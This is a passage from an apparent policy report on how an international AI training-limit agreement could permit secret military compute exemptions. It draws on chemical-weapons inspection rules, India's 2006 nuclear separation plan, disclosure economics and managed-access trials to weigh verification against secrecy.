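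The authors derived the figure of 16 in much the same way as one would derive an exempt allowance. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone could therefore do a small run that should have had approval, but a banned run would take too long to be practical. The authors saw one reason not to set the floor so low, which is that clusters below about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, but they say it might have to fall to eight.

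An online critic thought 16 H100-equivalents was too few. At 50% utilisation and the slower 16-bit speed, they would need 1,981 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far longer than the ban would last. The critic would accept about 50 years and, after allowing for a tenfold improvement in training methods, suggested 64 chips. A co-author replied that the draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which explains most of the difference, and that the 8-bit speed is the better one to use.

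On those terms, 64 H100-equivalents could complete a banned training run in about six months, so the reply seems right about the floor, given the limit. The critic's real objection is to the limit, since today's much larger runs have not caused a catastrophe.

Baker and colleagues propose a far higher floor of thousands of chips used for several months. Two thousand H100-equivalents running for 90 days would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times the limit in the MIRI draft.

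A stricter agreement creates more demand for exemptions and leaves less room to grant them. For example, a military cluster of 500 H100-equivalents would need no exemption under a floor in the thousands. It would need one under the MIRI floor, and could then complete a banned run in 46 days.

The MIRI draft does allow exceptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. These can permit a training run above the limit, but the agreement's technical body continues to oversee it, so the run is not exempt from verification.

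### Adding the chips that nobody can account for

The Verifier is also exposed to chips that the state has hidden and chips in clusters too small to monitor. An allowance for exempt chips that would be tolerable by itself may be too large when added to these.

Public data give a rough idea of how many chips could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without tracing them further. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

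Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of those 4.5 million as well. They expect about a million, roughly 5% of the total, to remain unaccounted for, and treat this as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, since a cluster would reach it only by containing every missing chip in the world.

Much less is publicly known about where the chips are. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the chips. It looked only for very large data centres that it could confirm from public sources, so the other 85% aren't necessarily hidden. Governments presumably know more, and an agreement would begin with declarations, but a Verifier would still have many chips to locate at the start.

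How many data centres satellites would find depends on the size of the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably identify data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents by their cooling equipment, though this claim relies on a single open study. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If the owner is actively trying to conceal a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

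Suppose that 5% of the invented state's chips are unaccounted for, the same share as in the world estimate. That adds 50,000 H100-equivalents to the 50,000 exempt ones. If another 10,000 sit in small clusters below the floor, the Verifier can't see what 110,000 are doing. Together, they could complete the yardstick run in 105 days, less than half the time the exempt sites alone would need. This is a worst case, because chips scattered over hidden rooms and small offices would be hard to combine efficiently.

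A designer can set the exemption allowance by subtracting the compute that might be hidden or scattered from the total unseen compute the Verifier can tolerate. If the Verifier can tolerate 100,000 unseen H100-equivalents and can't rule out 60,000 hidden or scattered ones, it can exempt 40,000. Better ways of finding hidden chips would therefore make exemptions easier to grant. Tighter checks on the chips it already monitors would not help much, since a state that wanted to cheat would use other chips.

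### A percentage or a fixed number

Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof verification system that covers 80% of a state's computing hardware and ask how worried the Verifier should be about the other 20%. They think the answer depends on why the states made the agreement and which hardware the system leaves out.

The state's total compute matters at least as much, because an exemption percentage that is almost irrelevant in a country with little compute could be intolerable in one with a lot. In the invented state, a 20% exemption would cover 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the yardstick run in 58 days. In a state with only 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would cover 2,000, and the same run would take about 16 years.

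The MIRI draft similarly argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, which is why an agreement has to track down existing chips as well as new ones. This is a good reason to write an exempt allowance as a number rather than a percentage. If the invented state doubled its stock to 2,000,000 chips, an allowance of 5% would grow to 100,000 and the time for the yardstick run would fall from 231 days to 116, without any renegotiation.

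However, a fixed number can be awkward between unequal states. Suppose the invented state's rival has 300,000 H100-equivalents. If both may exempt 50,000, the rival can shield a sixth of its computing, while the larger state can shield only a twentieth. If both may exempt 5%, the rival gets 15,000, and its generals will object that their enemy is allowed more than three times as many secret chips. The states could agree on a percentage with a fixed ceiling, which would stop the allowance from growing with every new data centre. Even then, better training methods would let the same chips produce more capable models each year, which is one reason to lower the ceiling over time.

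How much a state could gain by cheating with an unseen share of chips depends on the agreement's purpose. If both states have stopped training large models, the unseen 20% would be the only chips still used to train them, and even a fairly slow secret run could put the cheating state ahead. If both may keep training openly as long as they test their models, a secret run on 20% of the chips competes with open runs on the other 80%, so cheating brings much less of an advantage. A model trained in secret could still cause an accident in that case.

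It also matters which chips make up the 20%. Harack and colleagues note that negotiators might cover the newest AI chips first and older ones later. Counting chips in H100-equivalents adjusts for differences in speed, but not for differences in memory or in how well the chips connect to each other. A designer might therefore exempt more H100-equivalents of old, poorly connected chips than of chips in a new training cluster.

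Harack and colleagues also show how independent checks can reinforce each other. If a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another, it has a 1% chance of getting past both. At an exempt site where neither check applies, that chance is 100%. High confidence about the monitored chips therefore doesn't make up for not knowing how the exempt ones are used. The cap on exempt chips has to be low enough that the Verifier could tolerate it if all of them were fully misused.

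### How the chemical weapons treaty caps number and size

Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has limited both the number and the size of sites that make Schedule 1 chemicals, which are nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few uses except as weapons. States may still make small amounts for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, for example to test gas masks. The limits are in Part VI of the Verification Annex to the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

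The treaty's main limit is that a state may never hold more than one tonne in total for the permitted purposes, or acquire more than that in any year. The limit covers all the state's sites together, so opening another laboratory doesn't entitle it to more. A tonne is useful for testing equipment but very little for fighting a war. For comparison, the treaty's members declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons for destruction. The invented state's allowance of a twentieth of its chips is far more generous.

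The treaty then restricts where production may take place. As a rule, a state may make these chemicals at only one "single small-scale facility". There are three exceptions:

- One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes.
- Further facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.
- Laboratories may each make less than 100 grams a year for those same three purposes without declaring anything.

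The treaty doesn't limit how many research facilities or laboratories a state may have. It relies instead on the one-tonne limit, which is an imperfect substitute because inspectors can't add up what undeclared laboratories make. Exempting AI chips below a minimum size leaves the same gap.

If the chemical limits were scaled to an exempt total of 50,000 H100-equivalents, they would permit one main site and other sites of up to 500 H100-equivalents, with a floor of five. A floor of 16 is fairly close to that.

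The equipment at the single small-scale facility is also limited. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. A state that wanted to make a large quantity quickly would first have to rebuild the plant, which takes time and may attract attention.

A similar restriction could limit how AI chips connect. An exempt site might have to divide its 10,000 H100-equivalents into small groups with only slow links between them, which would suit running many copies of a finished model much better than training a large new one. Harack and colleagues describe hardware layouts like this that make it expensive to train a model beyond a set size. Inspectors would have to check the wiring before the site closed to outsiders, and would need a way to detect later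 changes.

An agreement could also limit how much computation the exempt chips perform each year, much as the treaty limits annual acquisition. The 50,000 exempt chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 50% utilisation. The state could keep all of them for emergencies but be allowed only a tenth of that computation in a normal year, with power meters as a rough check. Armies might value spare capacity in a crisis enough to accept such a limit. The limit would not prevent a state from breaking the rule, because the state would still have all the chips.

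The chemical precedent has one large weakness, because the single small-scale facility isn't secret. A state that plans to operate one must declare it, as OPCW (2020) reminded members after they had added new chemicals to Schedule 1. The OPCW checks the declared amounts through regular inspections and on-site instruments. The facility is exempt from a ban on production and is closely monitored to compensate, whereas an AI exemption would remove some of the monitoring itself. If states will tolerate at most a tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at a facility they can inspect, they should arguably set a stricter limit for AI sites that are closed to inspectors.

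Broad categories can cover new items without new rules. According to the same OPCW note, for example, the existing declaration rules applied to the added chemicals. An AI allowance written in H100-equivalents would likewise cover chips that don't exist yet, whereas one that listed chip models would need repeated revision.

### What a cap on training leaves out

The calculations above cover how long it takes to train a model. Running a trained model takes far less computing. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per parameter (a number learned in training) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, running on 16 H100-equivalents at 10% utilisation, would produce about 8,000 tokens per second, or nearly 700 million a day. An exempt site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could produce 625 times as much.

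A site that would need 3.2 years to train a very large model could therefore run an existing one on an enormous scale on its first day. Harack and colleagues warn that even a relatively small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so rules on use would require close examination of a large proportion of it, which would not be allowed at an exempt military site.

Modifying a finished model also takes little compute. The MIRI draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. One of the invented state's exempt sites would reach that limit in less than six hours. For that to take a year, the state could have only six exempt H100-equivalents, which is too few for an army to bother negotiating for.

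MIRI acknowledges that its framework concentrates on training. It proposes stopping early, before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, because controlling use would require more invasive measures. An exemption can fit into that plan if the models available to exempt sites are not yet dangerous. If they are already dangerous, limiting the number of chips is a poor safeguard. For example, two states that mainly feared AI-assisted cyberattacks would gain little by halving the exempt allowance to 25,000 H100-equivalents. They would need a rule on which models may be brought into an exempt site, and some way to check compliance.

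## What exemptions reveal to the other side

A rival can learn from a state's declaration of its exemptions without entering any site. Harack and colleagues mention this possibility but don't work out how much a rival could learn or what a state could do about it.

Some of the information that exemptions leak hurts the Prover, for example by showing a rival where to aim a missile. Other information helps both sides, because a Verifier that sees that an exempt programme is small has less reason to prepare for a large one.

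### Clues from outside the fence

A rival can learn more from which sites a state exempts than from how many, because a state with few exemptions will normally use them for whatever it most wants to hide. If a state could exempt five sites and later talks cut that to two, the two it kept would be obvious places to spy on.

The amount of compute at a site limits what it can do. A rival that knows a site has only 200 H100-equivalents can rule out very large training runs there, but not heavy use of a trained model.

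The location of exempt chips suggests their purpose. Chips beside a signals intelligence headquarters probably analyse intercepted messages, and chips at a drone base probably support the drones. If the exemption covers one job in a commercial data centre, the rival learns which company works for the armed forces. A state can deny its rival this information by withholding the locations.

Timing matters too. A request in the week after a border clash looks different from one on the first day of the financial year.

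Even if a state refused to report how many exempt chips it had, a rival could work out the number by subtracting the chips inspectors had accounted for from the state's total. Suppose the invented state declares a total of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors account for 950,000, leaving a remainder of 50,000. Without a declared total, the Verifier would have to estimate it from chip sales and imports. An estimate accurate to within 3% would put the remainder anywhere between 20,000 and 80,000, a range too wide to be much use. Better tracking of chips would narrow it. The remainder also includes any hidden chips, so if the state has declared 50,000 exempt chips and the Verifier can't account for 80,000, the Verifier has good reason to ask about the difference.

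### From two sites to five in one quarter

Suppose the invented state has two exempt sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each at the start of a quarter and five at the end. Its exempt compute has risen from 2% of the total to 5%, which uses up its allowance. A rival's analysts would probably first suspect a large secret AI project, or preparations for a conflict in which the army expects to run many more models.

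They would then want to know where the chips came from. If the state's total stayed at 1,000,000 chips, verified compute must have fallen from 980,000 to 950,000, so the state moved chips out of open data centres. If verified compute didn't fall, the state added 30,000 new chips. Orders placed long before would suggest that the state had planned the expansion and wasn't responding to an emergency. If the five sites hold only 4,000 chips each, the state has divided its original 20,000 among them, perhaps to make them harder to bomb.

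Several innocent explanations would remain. New buildings on a base may have opened on schedule, or an agency may have caught a spy and stopped admitting visitors. The state may be claiming exemptions now because it expects the allowance to shrink, or because it wants something to give up in the next negotiation. The chips could be doing civilian work too close to something secret.

The amount of exempt compute is a poor measure of military AI because it can include compute used by intelligence agencies and civilian projects, and it leaves out whatever the armed forces run on chips that are subject to verification.

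A rival could make a rough estimate of the chance that a large secret project has begun. Suppose that before seeing the jump, it put the chance of one beginning that quarter at 10%. Suppose also that a project would produce a jump like this 60% of the time, and that without one, innocent causes would do so 10% of the time. After seeing the jump, the rival should put the chance of a project at 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. If it already knew that new buildings were due to open, and so thought an innocent jump 30% likely, the answer would be about 18%. These inputs are invented, and real analysts would argue about all of them, but the difference between the two results shows why a state might want to announce its building plans in advance.

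The Prover's generals will dislike revealing this much. But the Verifier can tolerate exemptions partly because it has a chance of noticing a jump in their number. If the number had stayed at two throughout a crisis, the Verifier would have had some evidence that the Prover wasn't mobilising its secret computing.

### How much a count can reveal

Information theory gives a simple limit on what a rival can learn from the number of exemptions alone. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a state may use between 0 and N exemptions, there are N + 1 possible counts, and on average the count reveals at most

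log₂(N + 1) bits per period

For the invented state's five sites, the count leaks at most log₂(6), or about 2.6 bits a quarter. It leaks that much only if the rival considers all six possible counts, zero to five, equally likely. If the state always uses all five, the rival already knows the count and learns nothing from it.

The limit applies to the average, so one surprising quarter can reveal more. If the rival had thought there was only a 1% chance of seeing five sites, seeing them would give it log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. Information also accumulates across reports, up to 10.3 bits over four quarters.

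The count is also only one of the clues, and a negotiator who worried only about it would overlook clues that reveal more. An exact figure for exempt compute, anywhere from 0 to 50,000 H100-equivalents, could reveal up to 15.6 bits of information. Locating one site to the nearest square kilometre in a country of ten million square kilometres takes about 23 bits.

The number of bits a disclosure reveals doesn't measure the harm it does. Whether an army is about to attack is one bit of information, but it may be more useful to a rival than the coordinates of every data centre.

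### Why claiming secrecy is informative

Two economics papers from 1981 help explain why a rival might suspect a state merely for asking for an exemption. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it or stay silent, but can't lie without being caught. Sellers of the best products prove their quality. Buyers then think less of the remaining products, which gives sellers of the next best a reason to prove theirs too. This continues until only sellers of the worst products have no reason to speak, so buyers can safely assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

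The same reasoning applies to a data centre. Suppose a state knows how dangerous one of its sites is to a rival, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rival doesn't know and considers each value equally likely. If states kept all such sites closed, the rival would treat a closed site as a 3, the average. A state whose site was a 1 or a 2 would do better to open it. The rival could then infer that a closed site was a 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4, so a state with a 3 would open its site too. A state with a 4 would then do the same, and the rival would treat any site that stayed closed as a 5.

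Real states wouldn't go this far, because opening a site can do harm that the argument ignores. If inspectors would learn other secrets, opening the site might hurt the state as much as three extra points of suspicion. Even a state with a harmless site, rated 1, would then keep it closed, because opening it would be as bad as a rating of 4, while the rival would assume only a 3 if it stayed closed. Since every site would be closed, the rival would learn nothing from a closure. If opening a site did less harm, states would open their most harmless sites and keep the more dangerous ones closed.

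A state has an obvious reason unrelated to AI for keeping inspectors out of a missile base, so a rival should be more suspicious if the state exempts a data centre in an ordinary business park than if it exempts one inside the base.

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that everyone knows what the silent party would like others to believe. A seller always wants buyers to think the product is good, but an army may want its rival to think both that it is keeping the agreement and that it is too strong to attack. It might close a site to hide a forbidden project or, like Britain with its depleted stocks before the Second World War, to hide how little it has. The rival can't be sure which conclusion is the worst.

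### India's separation plan

Outsiders have calculated what India could do at nuclear sites it had kept closed. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and was largely shut out of international nuclear trade for decades. In July 2005, the United States offered to reopen that trade. In return, India promised to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and place the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards.

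*India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (Government of India, 2006) offered to have 14 of the country's 22 power reactors in operation or under construction under safeguards by 2014. Four were already under safeguards, and a contract with Russia required safeguards on two more that were still under construction. The new concession was eight Indian-built reactors, with one to come under safeguards in 2007, one in 2008, and two each in 2010, 2012 and 2014.

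By India's figures, the share of power-reactor capacity under safeguards would rise from 19% to 65%. The two Russian reactors account for a good part of the increase because they are much larger than the others. Without them, the share would have risen to about 50%.

The other eight power reactors, with a combined capacity of 2,350 megawatts, stayed outside safeguards. So did two fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium well suited to weapons, and the enrichment and reprocessing plants that served the weapons programme. India would decide for itself whether any future reactor was civilian. In Singh (2006), *Statement regarding the discussion on Civil Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh promised Parliament "no capping of our strategic programme" and said that India hadn't let the talks compromise any information important to national security.

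India's published plan let outsiders estimate how much plutonium its excluded reactors could produce. In *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*, Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006) combined the plan with public data on Indian reactors. At 80% of capacity, the eight excluded reactors would generate about 2.4 million megawatt-days of heat a year. Each tonne of uranium fuel yields about 7,000 megawatt-days, so they would use 338 tonnes a year. A tonne of spent fuel contains roughly 3.75 kilograms of plutonium, so the reactors would produce about 1,250 kilograms of it a year.

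This would be reactor-grade plutonium, which is harder to make into a bomb than weapon-grade but still usable. An operator can make weapon-grade plutonium in the same reactors by replacing the fuel about seven times as often. Mian and colleagues estimated several possibilities:

| Source | Plutonium per year | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| India's two existing weapons reactors | about 32 kg | weapon |
| Eight excluded power reactors, run normally | 1,250 kg | reactor |
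| One 220-megawatt power reactor, refuelled quickly | 150–200 kg | weapon |
| Extra from power reactors, given India's likely uranium supply | 60–100 kg | weapon |
| Prototype fast breeder reactor | about 130 kg | weapon |

A warhead needs about five kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, so one quickly refuelled power reactor could supply enough for 30 to 40 a year. But refuelling that quickly would raise the reactor's uranium use from 32 to 222 tonnes a year, and India was already mining less uranium than it needed. Mian and colleagues calculated that if India imported fuel for its safeguarded reactors and opened new mines, it would have 70 to 120 tonnes of its own uranium left over each year. That would be enough to produce the 60 to 100 kilograms of plutonium in the table.

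The draft of *Fissile material in South Asia and implications of US-India nuclear deal* put the combined effect at 40 to 50 weapons' worth a year, up from about seven. Most of the increase came from the breeder, which would have stayed outside safeguards even without the deal.

Mian and colleagues expected that, without the deal, 16 unsafeguarded Indian reactors would produce 2,200 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium a year. The plan would cut that by about 40%, which could be read as good news, but it didn't reassure Pakistan. In April 2006, the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons said the agreement would let India produce a significant quantity of weapons material, and that Pakistan would meet its own requirements for deterrence.

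American critics went further and took the exclusion of the eight reactors as evidence that India wanted a much larger arsenal. Tellis (2006) disputed this in *Atoms for War?*, arguing that India had historically been restrained in building weapons and already had enough uranium in the ground for any arsenal it was likely to want. He seems right that capacity doesn't prove intent, but a neighbour planning for the next decade can't easily ignore capacity.

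India could also have innocent reasons for leaving a reactor off the civilian list. The plan excluded any facility inside a "larger hub of strategic significance", even if the facility normally did no strategic work. Outsiders could easily miss this distinction. On the day the two governments agreed on the plan, *US-India nuclear accord*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reported that the remaining power reactors would be classified as military. According to a Harvard paper described in a later Dawn report, India told the IAEA in 2008 that it had a third category of facilities, civilian but not under safeguards.

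The location of the excluded reactors also led to speculation. India excluded all four reactors at Kaiga, on its west coast, and Mian and colleagues suggested that the site might therefore also have a reprocessing plant and a breeder reactor, like the complex near Madras. An AI developer whose data centre shared a site with an exempt one could attract similar speculation.

India's weapons stock remained hard to estimate. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Estimating India's nuclear weapons-producing capacity* compares a 2015 estimate that India had enough material for 75 to 125 weapons with a 2016 estimate that it could produce 356 to 492. *Countries*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, puts the stock of weapon-grade plutonium at about 0.7 tonnes, up from the 0.5 tonnes that Mian and colleagues estimated in 2006. One of the old weapons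 reactors alone could have produced the extra 0.2 tonnes in about a decade. This suggests that India didn't expand its stock as fast as it could have, but the panel's estimate attributes all the weapon-grade plutonium to the two old weapons reactors, so it isn't independent evidence about India's other reactors.

For AI, the rival would estimate exempt computation by multiplying the number of exempt chips by their speed and running time, instead of multiplying fuel by plutonium content. It would also consider the kind of site exempted. The Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that American experts judged the Indian plan by the types of facility it covered as well as their number. One breeder reactor mattered more than several ordinary reactors, and one tightly connected training cluster might similarly matter more than several sites full of older chips.

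India's plan didn't limit what the closed sites could produce or how many more India could build. A rival reading the hypothetical state's declaration would at least know that the total couldn't legally exceed 50,000 H100-equivalents.

### Reducing the leak

A state could report its exempt total in bands instead of exact numbers. If the invented state had to report only which of five bands of 10,000 H100-equivalents it fell into, the report could reveal at most 2.3 bits instead of 15.6. A rival could no longer match small changes in the total to individual deliveries. But the Verifier would have to assume the top of each band. It would count a state with 22,000 exempt chips as having 30,000, and adding a few hundred at the edge of a band could look like a jump of 10,000.

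The state could also report less often. If it could change its exemptions only once a year, the count would reveal at most 2.6 bits a year instead of 10.3, and the timing of a change would be much less informative. The army would have to plan ahead and might want an emergency clause, but using that clause would be very revealing.

A third party could receive the exact figures and tell each side only whether the other was within its cap, which would hide how much of its allowance a compliant state was using. Harack and colleagues suggest that credible third parties might carry out inspections at first, with the rivals taking over more of the work later. But both states would have to trust the third party's staff, who would be an obvious target for spies, and the misuse of inspection teams in Iraq gives states reason to worry. Publishing a combined total would give some cover only if several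 states took part. With two, a state that knew it had 20,000 of a total of 70,000 would know that the other had 50,000.

Delay protects information that loses its value quickly, such as the start of a military build-up, but does little to protect the location of a building that will stand for thirty years. It also gives the Verifier less warning. The invented state's five exempt sites could finish the yardstick run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 231 days, so a report delayed by a year could arrive after the run had ended. If the run began when the sites opened, a 90-day delay would leave the Verifier about 141 days to respond. Harack and colleagues add that a statement sealed for later release may be a lie that nobody discovers until long afterwards.

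States would hide changes in their needs most completely if each had a fixed number and size of exemptions and always used them in full. The invented state would keep five sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents in peace and in crisis. A rival could still study their locations, but it would learn nothing from the number of sites or their total compute. The states would have to resist giving up exemptions as gestures of goodwill. If one did, its rival would face pressure to follow, and the remaining exemptions would look more suspicious, much as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

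An army that declares more compute than it needs has to make the extra capacity look used from outside. If it needed only 20,000 H100-equivalents, it could declare 50,000 and leave three buildings almost empty, but their low power use might reveal the excess. It could instead fill them with ordinary work, such as weather forecasting or translation. This padding could be expensive, since the extra 30,000 chips would cost about $900 million at the 2025 price of an H100 if the state had to buy them.

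Padding also enlarges the share of compute that the Verifier can't see. The yardstick run would take about 579 days on 20,000 exempt H100-equivalents, but only about 231 days on 50,000. The Verifier couldn't tell whether the extra chips were still forecasting the weather. The army might like this arrangement because it could switch those chips to secret work overnight without changing its declaration.

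Some of this loss is smaller than it looks, because if the cap already allows for the misuse of every exempt chip, full use adds no danger that the Verifier hadn't accepted. The Verifier still loses the reassurance of seeing an allowance go unused, and the warning it would get if the other side started using it. Two states that mainly feared a surprise build-up might reasonably accept the leak of information to keep that warning. India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, already declare their nuclear facilities every year, as South Asian Voices' *The Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant (KKNPP)* notes.

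If the states choose fixed exemptions, they should keep them close to what each army needs. With an entitlement of 20,000 H100-equivalents, the army in this example would need no padding. During the negotiations, the state would reveal roughly how much secret computing it wanted, but it would not reveal this again every quarter.

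## Checking exempt sites without seeing their work

A cap on exempt compute is of little use if the Verifier can't tell whether the state keeps to it. One of the invented state's five exempt sites has a declared size of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The army won't let a rival see what the chips there are doing, but it may be willing to show that the site holds no more chips than it declared. It might even agree to prove that the secret work stayed within the agreement's limits, if it could do so without describing the work.

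### What a Verifier can learn from outside

A state can monitor a rival's sites by satellite without the rival's permission. Harack and colleagues think this kind of one-sided monitoring can show roughly how the rival is investing in compute and power, but can't reliably show what it computes. That is enough for a first check on a declared site. The Verifier can confirm that the building exists, that its cooling equipment suits about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that nobody has added a wing since last year. But a full hall and an empty one look much the same from above, so the images only give an upper limit on the site's compute.

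To get the actual number, inspectors could count the chips once, before the site closes to them, and then watch the gates:

chips inside = first count + arrivals − departures

If inspectors count 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, and 1,500 then arrive and 1,200 leave, the site holds 10,300, which is 300 over its declared size. The inspectors need to know what is in each crate but not where in the building it goes. Honest mistakes shouldn't matter much. If the army replaces 2,500 chips a year and the inspectors miss 4% of the arrivals, they lose track of 100 a year, or 1% of the site's chips. Smuggling is more worrying, but a person can carry only a few chips in a rucksack, and bringing in 10,000 extra chips would require lorries.

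Power use gives a separate check, but it works badly without the gate records because newer chips do more computing per watt. If the army replaced its H100s with chips twice as efficient, the site could run the equivalent of 20,000 H100s on the 10 megawatts normal for its size, and the meter reading wouldn't change. The meter also has to cover every power supply, including generators inside the fence.

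How often the Verifier reads the meter matters to the army. Thousands of chips work and pause together during large training runs, so a reading every second could reveal that the site is training a model. The Verifier would want to know this, but the army would probably consider it secret. A monthly total would hide most of this information and still limit how much computation the site could have done. At 10 megawatts, a 30-day month comes to 7,200 megawatt-hours. In that time, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

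### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors can answer some questions only by visiting the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for inspecting a place that holds secrets unrelated to the inspection. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory, declared or not. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure.

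The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The team includes no nationals of the host or of the state that requested the inspection, though the requesting state may send an observer. The host and the team then negotiate the site's boundary and what the team may see inside. At an undeclared site this can take days, because the host has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site, or five days including the minimum 12 hours' notice.

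Within 12 hours of the inspectors landing, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors take over this monitoring when they reach the boundary. There they can photograph traffic, search departing vehicles other than private cars, and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide.

Once inspectors are inside, managed access begins, and the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It may let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.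 If the host refuses access, it must offer another way of addressing the suspected violation, and it may not use national security as an excuse to hide a breach.

Most of this would work in a data centre. The army could cover labels and cabling, switch off screens and leave just enough of each rack visible for inspectors to count the chips. The duty to offer an alternative is probably the most valuable part to copy. If the army won't open a hall, it could let inspectors measure its power and cooling instead. "Every reasonable effort" is a vague standard, however, so an AI agreement could list acceptable alternatives in advance.

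The timetable works better for finding chips than for checking what software they ran. Five days is a short time to move 20,000 chips past people watching the exits, but plenty of time to stop a training run and wipe the records. An agreement could demand faster entry to exempt sites, since the state has already declared them. At most declared chemical facilities, inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours of landing and get in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

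The exit rules would also need to change. Under Part X, inspectors don't check people or vehicles entering the site, or people leaving it, because the main fear is that the host will remove evidence by vehicle. At an exempt AI site, the bigger fear is that the host will bring chips in. A cheating state would most want to take out a trained model, which a person could carry on a drive in their pocket.

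### What Britain learned at its own secret sites

No member of the treaty had received a challenge inspection by early 2001, almost four years after it took effect, according to a British *CWC inspection guide* (2001). Much of the practical evidence about managed access therefore comes from rehearsals. Britain believed it was the first country to hold them, a minister told Parliament in Hansard (1989). The Ministry of Defence ran six at government sites over two years to find out whether it could demonstrate compliance and still protect its secrets, another minister said in Hansard (1990).

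The first two exercises took place at ordinary ammunition depots. Britain's report on them is in the United Nations record of the 1989 disarmament talks in Geneva. At one depot, four inspectors had two days to examine about 20 square kilometres and more than 200 storage buildings. They could go anywhere and have any case of ammunition opened. Neither depot held anything very secret, so for the second exercise the organisers invented some "sensitive" areas with little or no access. The inspectors got only a schematic plan of that site, and the staff limited their answers to matters relevant to chemical weapons. The inspectors still felt they had learned what they needed. The report left open how much covering up was acceptable and called for guidelines.

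Later trials were held at much more sensitive sites. Cooper (1990), technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, described two of them in *Inspections on Request*. He wrote that early inspectors had grown frustrated at having to argue for every bit of access, particularly when the building they finally entered was empty. They became more suspicious and asked for more, so the British let them choose.

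At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts invited inspectors to enter any 20% of the bunkers. Some of the bunkers they chose contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while staff covered the sensitive parts, and checked that nobody carried anything out. They could then look for chemical weapons without learning what the whole station held. They had no portable instruments for testing what was inside a weapon without opening it, which Cooper thought would have easily resolved the question.

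The other site designed and made components for nuclear weapons. The hosts divided its most sensitive building into about 40 zones and let the inspectors pick up to 20% of them. Inside each zone, the hosts covered many objects, but the inspectors considered them all too small to hide anything relevant. In a few very secret zones, the inspectors picked again from sub-zones. Cooper reported that the inspectors couldn't work out what the building was for, even though one of them was a nuclear scientist.

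If something is hidden in one of a building's 40 zones, inspectors who check eight zones at random have only a 20% chance of checking that one. Their chance of checking at least one zone with something hidden in it rises to 69% if there are five such zones, and to 92% if there are ten. Cooper's view that a free choice of zones all but ruled out chemical weapons anywhere in the building therefore seems too strong. A 20% risk might still deter a government that had a lot to lose, but checking eight zones doesn't establish that the building is clean.

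The method should work better for counting chips, because a large breach takes up space. Suppose the exempt hall has 40 zones with 250 H100-equivalents in each, and no zone has room for more than 1,000. To hide another 20,000, the army would have to overfill at least 27 zones. The chance that eight randomly picked zones would include none of those is about one in 60,000. The zones must cover the whole building, including the rooms the army describes as storage.

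Britain ran these exercises at its own sites, and Cooper worked for the delegation promoting the results. Real inspectors sent at a rival's request might be harder to satisfy, and a real host might be less cooperative than the British staff, as Iraq was at its presidential sites. Britain did later hold two joint trials with Germany, and CBW Events' document list, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*, includes their report from February 1991.

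Even with better rehearsals, managed access could show inspectors how many AI chips a site has, but not what the chips were used for. Chips engaged in a forbidden training run look exactly like chips translating radio intercepts, whereas nerve agent in a bunker is itself a violation.

### A sealed list of exempt sites

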